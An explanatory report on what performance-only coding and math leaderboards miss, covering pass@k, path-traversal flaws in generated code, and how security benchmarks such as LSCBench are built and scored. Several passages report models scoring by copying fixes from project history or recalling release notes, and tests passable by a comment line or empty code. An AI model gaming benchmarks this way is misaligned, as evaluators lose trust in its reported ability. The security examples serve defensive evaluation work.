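# Insecure code and unstable answers: what performance-only AI benchmarks miss and how to measure it

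## What coding and math leaderboards measure

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic way of marking the answers, and a leaderboard ranks models by the share of tasks they get right. Developers consult leaderboards when they choose a model, and companies publish their own models' results with each release. Programming and mathematics suit this kind of test because a computer can mark the answers by running tests on a program or comparing a number with the known answer.

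A performance-only benchmark reports only the share of tasks a model solves. Anyone who relies on a model's answers also needs to know whether its code is secure and its answers are stable. Working code can still contain a flaw that lets an attacker in, and a model that solves a task once may fail it when the same request is repeated or reworded. Several research groups therefore want an evaluation battery, which is a set of tests that covers more than correctness, run on the same model with the results shown side by side. How much a battery would add depends on what a correctness score already measures.

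### Scoring code

Before 2021, researchers mostly judged machine-written code by how closely its text resembled a reference solution, which is a poor guide because two programs can share most of their text and behave differently. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) proposed running the code instead and introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems. For each problem, the model receives the first line of a function and a short description of what the function should do, and writes the rest. Software then runs the result against unit tests, which feed the function an input and compare its output with the expected one. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, and a solution counts only if it passes them all. The functional pass rate is the share of problems with a passing solution. Codex, the model introduced in the paper,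 reached 28.8% with one attempt per problem. GPT-3, an earlier general-purpose model, reached 0%.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests models on whole software projects rather than isolated functions. Each task is a bug report or feature request that the maintainers of one of 12 open-source Python projects later resolved. The model gets the report and the project as it was before the change, and must produce a patch, a set of edits to the files. It can't see the tests used to grade the patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed, while others already passed and must still pass, to check that the patch breaks nothing else. A patch must pass all of these tests to count as correct.

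Work of this kind takes many steps, so current leaderboards often rank coding agents, which combine a model with software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. The score then depends partly on that software. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, deals with this by testing every model in the same setup, which it describes in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

Benchmarks are replaced quickly. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks screened by software engineers, came out in August 2024, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. The company recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. It withdrew that recommendation later in the year because about 30% of those tasks are broken, by its estimate in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already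 dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied the fixes from the projects' recorded history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Announcements in autumn 2026 give results on newer benchmarks such as DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and FrontierSWE.

### Temperature and pass@k

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. Temperature *T* makes each token's chance proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/*T*. If two candidates have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%. At temperature 0,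 the software always picks the most likely token. A score from a run with random draws therefore depends partly on chance.

Chen and colleagues built a measure on this. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem passes the tests. They drew *n* = 200 attempts per problem, counted the *c* that passed, and averaged the following over all problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

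The pass@*k* estimate is one minus the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no success. With ten attempts (*n*) and three successes (*c*), pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)^*k*, is biased and gives 0.83 for pass@5 on the same data.

Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt (pass@1) and 70.2% with a hundred (pass@100). The extra attempts help a user who can test each one and keep one that works, but pass@1 is the relevant score for a user who receives a single answer and has no tests for it. Large values of *k* also favour more varied output. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Since pass@k can only rise with *k*, a model that is right only occasionally can still score well when *k* is large. A user who needs a good result every time would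 look at pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed.

### Scoring mathematics

Most mathematics benchmarks grade a model by its final answer. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard original problems by expert mathematicians, does this strictly. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, describes the procedure in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The model may reason at length and run Python code, within a limit of one million tokens, and then submits a small Python function that returns its answer, often an integer or a symbolic expression. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong or missing one earns 0. The instructions also ask the model to explain its reasoning, but the explanation earns no points, so a correct guess scores as much as a derivation.

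Some math tests grade the argument itself. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, human experts grade written proofs. A model can also write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, where a program checks every step. This check determines whether the proof is valid, but not whether the model would find it again if given the same problem. Insecure code has no counterpart in mathematics, so only the stability half of the critique applies to math leaderboards.

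### Working code that an attacker can use

Suppose the task is to write a function that unpacks a tar archive, a single file that bundles many others, into a given folder. A model returns this:

```python
import tarfile

def unpack(archive, folder):
    with tarfile.open(archive) as tar:
        tar.extractall(folder)
```

A tester would bundle two text files, unpack them and compare the contents. Further tests might cover an archive with subfolders, an empty one and a very large one. The function passes all of these tests.

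Each entry in a tar archive has its own file path, and the format does not restrict that path. An attacker can name an entry `../../home/ana/.bashrc`, where each `..` means "go up one folder". If a program unpacks the archive into `/srv/uploads`, this path leads to Ana's home directory. If the program has permission to write there, it overwrites the script that runs whenever Ana opens a terminal, and the attacker's commands run the next time she opens one. Any visitor could try this on a website that unpacks the archives its visitors upload.

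More tests of the same kind would not help. Python offers a safer version of the call, `tar.extractall(folder, filter="data")`, which refuses entries that lead outside the folder. *PEP 706* (Viktorin, 2023), the design document for this feature, introduced such filters so that a program can reject files or change their metadata during extraction. When all of an archive's entries belong inside the folder, as the task description assumes, the original and safer functions leave the same files with the same contents. Tests of intended behaviour use only such archives and check only those files, so both functions would get the same result even on ten thousand of them. Telling the functions apart requires a hostile archive and a check that no file elsewhere on the disk has changed, which the task description does not request. A test that runs a program on an attack input and checks whether the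 attack works is called a security test.

A tester who writes down the requirement to stay inside the folder and builds a hostile archive to check it has written a security test, even if anyone would consider that requirement part of the intended function. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) provides two reference programs for each of 119 programming tasks. One passes the functional tests but fails at least one security test, and the other passes both sets of tests. Each pair shows that working code can contain the flaw and that a programmer can remove it without losing the function.

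Security specialists classify such flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of types of software weakness that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. The archive flaw belongs to CWE-22, path traversal, in which a program builds a file path from outside input and fails to keep it within the intended directory. People make this mistake too. CIRCL's *Improper Limitation of a Pathname to a Restricted Directory ('Path Traversal')*, an entry in a public database run by Luxembourg's computer-incident centre, lists 14,073 known vulnerabilities of this type, including a January 2026 archive flaw in the Python package jaraco.context that also affects the widely used packaging tool setuptools.

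The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard measure of severity, rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10 by how easily an attacker can reach it and how much damage follows. GitHub's *Arbitrary file write during tarfile extraction*, a rule in its static analysis tool (which searches source code for insecure patterns without running it), gives the unprotected tar call a security severity of 7.5. A piece of code on its own has no exact CVSS score because, as Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Model to Breach*, the rating depends partly on where the code will run and what privileges an attacker would need there. They instead use a typical score for the code's CWE type.

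Whether the function is vulnerable also depends on the Python version. Python 3.12 only warns about the unprotected call, while 3.14 makes the safe filter the default, according to the discussion of *PEP 721*. The five lines above are therefore open to the attack under Python 3.13 but not under 3.14. A security score for this task means little unless the Python version is reported with it.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on the tasks of Peng and colleagues. Inspection of the archive-extraction solutions showed that the Python ones called `extractall` without a filter, while the C and C++ ones copied the prompt's extraction example, which had no path check. Most Go solutions included a containment check that the model had written itself. For all but two of the newest models, at least half of the working solutions to the CWE-22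 (path traversal) tasks failed the security test. Several weakness types have only one or two tasks, so this result applies more to those tasks than to path traversal in general.

### Two claims in the critique

Critics of performance-only benchmarks claim that leaderboards and model announcements omit vulnerability rates and stability. They also claim that readers cannot infer either one from the published scores, which requires different evidence to establish.

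The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, include forty rows of results. None gives how often Astra's own code is open to attack, or how much its results change when somebody rewords the tasks. Five rows concern cybersecurity, but they measure skills such as exploiting known vulnerabilities and working out what a compiled program does. Most releases of coding models also report correctness but almost never security, as Vallez and colleagues noted. Some releases give partial information about stability. OpenAI states that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, so on at least roughly a ninth of the tasks, one attempt could fail where another succeeded.

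Leaving out security and stability is a serious problem only if correctness scores don't reliably predict them. If models with higher correctness scores also wrote safer code and gave steadier answers in a predictable way, a buyer could estimate all three from the existing leaderboard.

The archive example shows one reason to expect functional benchmarks to miss insecure code. Functional tests pass the safe and the unsafe function alike, so the share of code that both works and is secure could be anywhere from zero to the functional pass rate. Another reason is that many tasks leave little room for security flaws. A model cannot write a path-traversal flaw in a function that sums the odd numbers in a list, for example. Peng and colleagues observe that most tasks in functional benchmarks are algorithmic puzzles without security-critical operations such as handling files or starting other programs.

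An average score also doesn't show how stable a model's answers are. One model can score 80% by always solving the same four fifths of the tasks, and another by solving every task four times out of five. If a task counts only when the model solves it five times in a row, the first model still scores 80%, but the second scores about 33%. Real results fall between these extremes. On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%) in each of two runs. It solved eight different problems across the runs, but only four of them both times. The identical scores don't show this difference, some of which may come from the runs using different software.

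A correctness score does not logically determine security or stability, but it could still predict them in practice. Whatever makes a model better at programming may also teach it to check file paths. The early evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that Codex models often chose clearly insecure settings when asked to set up encryption, with no robust trend across a tenfold range of model size, though the test covered only two kinds of setting and models from 2021. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the newest flagship in every family they studied produced more code that was both working and secure than the first one did. Yet in those newest flagships, released between February and July 2026, between 13% and 28% of all solutions worked but failed a security test. On stability, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models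 on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Researchers need to measure correctness, security and stability on the same models to learn how well the first predicts the others, especially among models with similar correctness scores.

### The case for correctness scores, and saturation

Correctness scores became the standard for good reasons. Running a few unit tests takes little computing and no human judgement, whereas Peng and colleagues had to write two sets of tests and at least two reference programs for every task. The scores are objective in that anyone with the same tests and the same patch should reach the same verdict. They let outsiders compare models from rival companies, provided the setup is uniform, and they track progress over time. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months,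 a change that user impressions could not have documented so plainly. Correctness also arguably comes first, because a program that does nothing is useless even though, as Peng and colleagues note, it avoids every vulnerability.

Objective grading can still be wrong. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Errors can also inflate scores. If 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken tasks, and OpenAI did find tasks whose tests accept incomplete fixes. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. These are flaws in particular benchmarks more than in measuring correctness, and auditors could find them because each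 result can be traced to a specific test or answer. Security tests can have the same kinds of errors.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish them from each other or from a better model. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest part, became saturated quickly. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% and GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%, as reported in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The first two scores are from the version before the corrections, so the comparison is rough. Of the 43 problems in the corrected Tier 4, two are public and don't count toward the score. Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the remaining 41, so a stronger model could beat it by at most one problem. Tier 4 still separates weaker models. In OpenAI's table, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 87.8% and Claude Opus 5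 scores 73.2%.

Flawed tests can lower the highest achievable score below 100%. The defects that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified affect about 82 of its 500 tasks, so a model without prior knowledge of the answers could in practice score at most about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Memory also contributed to scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them it recalled details from the release notes of a later version of the software.

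Scores can also cluster well below the maximum. On DeepSWE, four models from three companies score between 72.7% and 74.1% in OpenAI's table. Even on a 500-task benchmark, a score in that range has a standard error of about two points, so the order of the four models means little. Other benchmarks still separate models. The same four range from 19.1% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. On FrontierSWE v2, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2% by November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Harder benchmarks keep being released, and models are still far from solving all of them.

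For someone choosing a model, though, a measure is useful to the extent that the candidates differ on it. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1 on its general and coding indices, but Astra cost about 40% as much per task on the general index and about 60% as much on the coding one. Vulnerability rates could also separate models with similar scores. Among the four newest flagships, Santos de Moura and colleagues found a 15-point spread in the share of code that works but fails a security test, which is about ten times the spread among the same models on DeepSWE.

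## Building and scoring a test for insecure code

Anyone who builds a test for insecure code must decide what the prompt asks for, how much code the model writes, how to recognise a vulnerable program and how to turn the results into a score. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) document these decisions in unusual detail for LSCBench, a test of coding agents that they released in October 2026. Its 450 tasks come from 150 real vulnerabilities.

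### What the prompt asks for

The prompts in LSCBench describe what the software should do and never mention security. People who request code from an agent usually do the same, and many of them check only whether the result works. Testing with these prompts therefore measures the security of the code such users would receive.

A prompt that mentions security tests whether the model can write safe code when reminded, and the results can be very different from those without a reminder. Wu and colleagues reran four of their six agents with one extra sentence asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The share of tasks with working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol, by about 16 points for Qwen3.8-Max and 17 for GLM-5.3, but by only one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It is useful to test with and without the reminder, but a score is hard to interpret unless readers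 know which prompt produced it.

In *BAXBENCH*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) tried a more specific reminder, a prompt that listed every vulnerability the application might contain and how to avoid it. Every model they tried it on produced its highest share of working and secure programs with this prompt, although fewer programs worked overall. Vero and colleagues call the prompt unrealistic because a developer would have to foresee every flaw before requesting the code.

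A prompt can bias a security test even if it never mentions security. For example, if a specification tells the model to pass a command to the system shell as one string, the model may fail the test because it followed instructions. In LSCBench, every clause of a specification must be true of both the vulnerable and the repaired program. *RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) generates Python tasks automatically and uses a language model to reject any prompt that prescribes, forbids or implies a particular library or function.

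The choice of tasks also affects the vulnerability rate. Evaluators pick tasks in which a flaw is possible. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues keep a prompt only if one small model can solve it and an analysis tool finds a weakness in another model's solution. If the tool finds nothing, they reword the prompt up to three times to encourage riskier choices. Wu and colleagues took most of their tasks from public vulnerabilities and gave priority to those with large fixes in large projects. Vulnerability rates on tasks like these are useful for comparing models on the same tasks, but a rate of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of a model's everyday code is open to attack.

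### How much code the model writes

A task can cover a single function, a whole file or an entire project. Short tasks take little compute to run and make it easy to see which lines caused a failure. In CWEval, the benchmark by Peng and colleagues, solutions average about 10 lines. But most of the design of a short task is fixed in advance. If a function receives a file name and returns the file's contents, there is only one place to check the path. In a complete application, the model also has to decide where outside data enters, where it goes and which component checks it.

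LSCBench turns each vulnerability into tasks of three sizes, which makes it possible to vary the amount of code while the flaw stays the same:

- **Function:** Wu and colleagues remove the smallest complete function around each line that the official fix changed. The median task removes 94 lines. A gap with the exact shape of the fix would have shown the agent where the problem was.
- **File:** They remove every file that the fix changed, with a median of 480 lines.
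- **Repository:** They remove the project's whole source code if it has fewer than 8,000 lines, and otherwise a part of it that includes the affected files. The median is 2,480 lines.

The last label somewhat overstates how much code is removed, since only 68 of the 150 repository tasks remove all of the source code. In nine, the agent rewrites only the files that the fix changed, as in the file task.

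### Static analysis as the grader

Early security benchmarks relied heavily on static analysis. Among the common tools, Bandit checks the structure of a Python program for known risky constructions, and Semgrep compares code with patterns written in much the same syntax. CodeQL stores the program in a database and can follow data from one function to another, for instance from a web request to a database command. These tools are fast, and nobody has to write an attack for each task.

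One of the first such benchmarks was Asleep at the Keyboard, which Hammond Pearce and colleagues released in 2021. It tested GitHub's coding assistant Copilot on 54 scenarios covering 18 weakness types. Pearce and colleagues checked the suggestions with CodeQL and by hand, and found about 40% of them vulnerable.

Siddiq and Santos (2022), in *SecurityEval Dataset*, followed with 130 Python prompts covering 75 weakness types. They checked Copilot's answers with CodeQL, Bandit and manual review. CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 24 answers (18.46%), Bandit in 14 (10.77%), and manual review in 96 (73.84%). CodeQL found at most a quarter of the flaws that the reviewers did, since some of its alarms may have been false. The comparison slightly understates the tools' performance, because an alarm counted only if it named the weakness type that the prompt targeted.

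A year later, in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) reported much better figures for a detector with 189 rules covering 50 weakness types in eight programming languages. They labelled 50 model answers per language by hand and compared the labels with the detector's results. Of the answers the detector flagged, 96% were insecure (its precision). It flagged 79% of the insecure answers (its recall), so it counted about a fifth of them as secure.

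The high recall is probably due in part to how Bhatt and colleagues built the tasks. They ran the same detector over open-source code and turned the passages it flagged into prompts, so models were likely to reproduce patterns that the detector's rules already covered.

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, show how strongly recall depends on the tasks. They ran Semgrep and Bandit on working programs from three benchmarks and compared the alarms with each benchmark's own verdict. That verdict came from security tests on SecEvalPlus, from attacks on the running application on BaxBench (the benchmark by Vero and colleagues), and from a language model acting as judge on RiskyPy. The figures for one of their models, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, were:

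| Benchmark | Working programs that were insecure | Insecure programs that the tools flagged (recall) | Flagged programs that were insecure (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| BaxBench | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% |

On RiskyPy, the tools flagged 89.6% of all working programs, so despite their high recall, a flag gave almost no information about whether a program was insecure. On BaxBench, flagged programs were slightly less likely to be insecure than working programs overall. The most common flag there was for servers that accept connections on all network addresses, which the task requires.

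Static analysis also misses whole kinds of flaw. It works well when dangerous code is present, as with the unprotected `extractall` call in the archive example. But *SPLASH* (2026), a study of how to find flaws in generated code, notes that a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. Suppose a web page displays an invoice to anyone who enters its number. Every line of code may be harmless, but the program is flawed because it never checks who is asking. Rules can also be too narrow. One CodeQL rule for careless checks of web addresses looks for Python's `in` operator and for unsafe calls to `startswith` and `endswith`, so it misses programs that make the same mistake with `find`.

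Static analysis is a reasonable way to compare the security of programs if the tool misses about the same share of flaws in everything it compares. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) uses 41 CodeQL rules to compare many programs under one protocol and treats the result as a proxy for security, not a guarantee. Siddiq and Santos likewise suggest that the tools could help with quick comparisons. But the assumption of equal misses fails once a developer uses the tool to improve the code. Lunghi and colleagues tested methods that pass analyzer alarms to the model or use them to steer its revisions. On RiskyPy, the share of working programs without alarms rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the separate security judge confirmed a significant gain in only two.

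### Running attacks

CWEval includes an insecure reference program for each task, which confirms that the security tests can fail. One of its path-traversal tests creates real files, runs the generated program and inspects the content it returns. The test doesn't depend on how the program prevents the attack, so any defence that works will pass.

BaxBench applies this approach to complete applications. The model writes a backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server and answers users' requests. Vero and colleagues wrote 28 specifications for applications such as a calculator, a message board and a store for credit card numbers. They paired each with 14 software frameworks in six programming languages, which gives 392 tasks. Their software starts the application in an isolated container, sends it ordinary requests to see whether it works, and then attacks it. Most attacks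 use only the application's public interface, so the same attack can test a backend written in Python or Rust. Others check what the application has stored, such as unencrypted passwords in its database.

Security experts listed suspected attacks, then extended the list after studying solutions written by people and by GPT-4o. On average, a specification has attacks for 3.3 weakness types. When Vero and colleagues tested 11 models in early 2025, the highest functional pass rate was about 60%, and the highest rate for backends that were both working and secure was 35%. Attacks succeeded against roughly half of the working programs.

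A successful attack proves that a program is vulnerable, but a program that withstands it may still be vulnerable to others. The share of programs that pass a set of sound attacks is therefore an upper limit on the share that is secure. Static analysis gives no such limit, because it both flags secure code and misses vulnerabilities, but it can examine paths through a program that no test takes. Vero and colleagues argue that attacks derived from the application's specification cover the threats that matter in use. This is convincing only to the extent that the experts thought of the right attacks. SecureAgentBench, another recent benchmark, uses attacks to check for a known vulnerability and static analysis to look for others.

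Some security tests check for particular text instead of insecure behaviour. Wu and colleagues took many of their vulnerabilities from a collection called CVE-Factory, whose tests often searched the source code for a keyword or an error message. Adding a single comment line to a vulnerable program was enough to pass one of them. In another benchmark, SALLM, a test for unauthorised file deletion looks for the expected error message without checking that the file still exists. Anyone who judges a security benchmark should read a few of its tests to see what they check.

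### Reviewers and proofs

A human reviewer can notice flaws that no rule or test covers, but manual review is slow and reviewers apply different standards. Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineering experts, with seven and eight years of experience, to judge the same 50 programs. They agreed on 33 (66%). One expert considered 20 programs insecure and the other considered 33 insecure, so the vulnerability rate would be 40% or 66% depending on the grader.

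A language model can do the reviewing at far lower cost. The judge that Lunghi and colleagues used agreed with one expert on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%, more often than the experts agreed with each other. The judge is therefore about as good as another reviewer, but using it doesn't settle what should count as insecure when the experts disagree.

People agree more when they have a narrower question to judge. Wu and colleagues had experts review the task specifications against a written list of defects, and two experts working independently reached the same verdict on more than 93% of 30 tasks. This suggests using expert time to build good tests, which then grade every answer the same way.

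Machine-checked proofs offer much stronger assurance for some properties. In formal verification, someone states a property precisely, such as "this function never writes outside its memory buffer", and proves that it holds for every input the statement covers. A proof checker then verifies each step, as Lean does for mathematics. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that language models suit this work because the checker rejects any invalid proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

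Formal verification used to take years of expert effort per project. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. A Ukrainian news report, РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, explains the procedure. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications and proved that 239 entry points to the libraries don't crash under stated conditions. It also found bugs that years of testing had missed, including one in an image decoder that appears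 only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory.

A benchmark could grade code this way, and a proof would cover inputs that no tester thought to try. But a proof holds only for the stated property and assumptions, and the October proofs cover single-threaded programs for one type of processor in a simulated Linux environment. A failed attempt is hard to score because the program may be insecure or the model may not have found the proof. The method works well for memory errors because the same property applies to almost any program. It helps less with the invoice page, where somebody must first decide who may see which invoice.

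### From verdicts to scores

If the score is the share of programs that withstand every attack, a program that does nothing counts as secure. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) give a real example in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*. When they applied a technique for making generated code safer, the model's new answer contained only import statements and the first line of a function, which would pass every security test.

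A security score can mislead if it ignores whether the code works. One method that Lunghi and colleagues tested on BaxBench reduced the share of applications they could successfully attack from 32.1% to 22.2%. But many of the applications no longer started, and the share that both worked and withstood the attacks fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) examined PromSec, which rewrites prompts to obtain safer code. CodeQL rated 98.5% of its output as secure, but only 15.5% also worked and passed the study's other checks.

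The solution is to run functional and security tests on the same programs and count how many pass both. If *N* is the number of tasks, *F* the number of programs that work and *J* the number that work and are also secure, the main measures are:

$$\text{functional pass rate} = \frac{F}{N} \qquad \text{joint pass rate} = \frac{J}{N}$$

$$\text{functionality-security gap} = \frac{F-J}{N} \qquad \text{conditional vulnerability rate} = \frac{F-J}{F}$$

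Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, 90 of its programs work, and 25 of those are also secure. The functional pass rate is 90% and the joint pass rate is 25%. The gap is 65 percentage points, so 65 of the 100 programs work but are insecure. The conditional vulnerability rate is 65/90, or 72%.

A buyer can use the joint pass rate to see how often a request produces code that is fit to use. Someone who already has a program that passes its functional tests can use the conditional vulnerability rate to estimate how likely it is to be vulnerable. The gap is harder to interpret because it also shrinks when a model gets worse at programming. If a model completes 30 of 100 tasks, 5 of them securely, the gap is only 25 points, but 83% of its working programs are vulnerable. Published work uses various names for the joint pass rate, including "combined rate" in Lunghi and colleagues and "sec_pass@1"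 in BaxBench.

A joint rate can also reveal progress that a fall in functionality would hide. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a small model, repair its own code whenever Bandit raised an alarm. The share of programs that worked fell from 57.4% to 29.7%, but the share that worked and had no Bandit alarms rose from 3.0% to 17.8%. When the model reviewed its code without the tool, the share that worked and passed Semgrep fell from 19.8% to 7.9%. Both results depend on static analysis, which can be wrong.

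Counting a task as solved when any of several attempts succeeds can also overstate how often users get secure code. Suppose that each attempt in the example has an independent 25% chance of being both functional and secure. The chance of at least one success in five attempts (pass@5) is then 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, but a user who ships the first answer gets a functional and secure program only 25% of the time. Keeping the first program that passes functional tests barely helps, since only 28% of working programs are secure (25 out of 90). The user would need security tests to pick out a secure one, and most users have none. Averaging the results over several attempts avoids this problem. BaxBench does this for most models in its main results, and LSCBench gives each agent one attempt per task.

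### How LSCBench selects and checks its tasks

Wu and colleagues started with 326 vulnerabilities. They took 226 from CVE-Factory, and five security experts built another 100 in Java from flaws in their own companies' software. The experts considered CVE-Factory's tests unfit for grading, so they rewrote them with help from Qwen3.8-Max. Each new security test had to attack the running program from outside and observe its behaviour. They kept 315 vulnerabilities whose tests worked as intended.

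The next step was to create the three sizes of task and remove anything that would give away the answer, including compiled copies of the missing code and the project's version history. Some models had copied fixes from such history on SWE-Bench Pro. This left 267 vulnerabilities with all three tasks intact. Qwen3.8-Max then wrote the specifications without access to the official fix. A second agent, which had the fix, looked for clauses that revealed it or required the vulnerable design, and the experts reviewed the result. That left 254 vulnerabilities, which a final round of checks reduced to 247. The experts chose 150 of these to balance programming languages and cover the most important weakness types.

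At several points, Wu and colleagues ran the tests on control solutions whose correct verdict they already knew:

| Control solution | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| The original vulnerable program | must pass | must fail |
| The vulnerable program with the fix pasted in as comments | no requirement | must fail |
| The program with the official fix | must pass | must pass |
| No code written | must fail | must fail |

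The comments in the second control contain the whole fix but don't change what the program does, so a test that passes this program must be checking the code's text. The last control covers the empty program. In LSCBench, security tests that can't run count as failed, and they reach the program through the same interface as the functional tests, so an agent that writes nothing should earn no credit for security. In the final round, eight of 762 tasks still gave credit, mostly because a server that couldn't start couldn't be attacked. Wu and colleagues discarded the seven vulnerabilities involved.

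The controls seem to have worked, since only 40 of the six agents' 2,700 attempts passed the security tests without passing the functional ones. But the controls confirm only that the tests give the right results for the known flaw and the known fix, not that they cover every way to attack a new program.

Several of the researchers also have a possible conflict of interest, because they belong to the team behind Qwen3.8-Max. The model helped write the tests and specifications and was also one of the models tested. Wu and colleagues see no sign that it had an advantage, since it finished in the middle of the field. This isn't conclusive, because it might have finished lower if another model had helped write the tasks.

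### Results for six agents

Each agent worked without internet access or human help, took up to 500 steps per task and never saw the tests. The gap and the conditional vulnerability rate below follow from the published counts:

| Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Gap (points) | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 66.0 | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 64.4 | 72.3% |
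| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 67.3 | 75.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 65.8 | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 55.6 | 75.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 74.9 | 82.0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the smallest gap by almost nine points, but only because fewer of its programs work. Its working programs are vulnerable as often as GLM-5.3's.

Even the conditional vulnerability rate isn't a perfectly fair comparison, because each model's working programs come from a different set of tasks. A weak model might complete mainly the easy ones. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared the agents on the 271 tasks that all six completed. The results barely changed. Between 72% and 75% of the working programs were vulnerable for five models, and 83% were for Kimi-K3.

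Larger tasks were harder to complete. When tasks grew from single functions to repositories, the functional pass rate fell from 93.3% to 88.7% for Claude Fable 5 and from 84.0% to 61.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Security didn't follow the same pattern. GPT-5.6-Sol's joint pass rate rose from 20.0% to 30.7%, even though fewer of its programs worked. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the surrounding structure and reproduce the original flaw, while an agent writing a whole module chooses its own checks.

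The paper describes the joint pass rate as flat or rising with task size for every model, but its figures show the rate falling from 22.7% to 16.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 24.7% to 22.0% for GLM-5.3. DeepSeek's rate fell almost entirely because more of its programs didn't work. The share of its working programs that were vulnerable barely changed, from about 73% on function tasks to 74% on repository tasks.

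Success at one size is a poor predictor of success at the others. Claude Fable 5 did best, but it avoided the same vulnerability at all three sizes in only 18 of the 150 cases. The agents also succeeded on different tasks. At least one of the six produced working and secure code in 44.0% of tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single agent. A user could reach the higher figure only by knowing which agent to trust on each task, just as getting the best of several attempts requires knowing which attempt to trust.

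Remembering public code may have lowered some of the models' scores. Most of the vulnerabilities come from open-source projects that the models could have seen in training. The experts examined 20 failed attempts per model and found that GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the project's original code, including the flaw. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, remembering a project helped models pass.

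The type of weakness made the largest difference. Across all six agents, the joint pass rates were:

| Weakness family | Vulnerabilities | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3% |
| Paths and file handling | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection | 40 | 23.9% |
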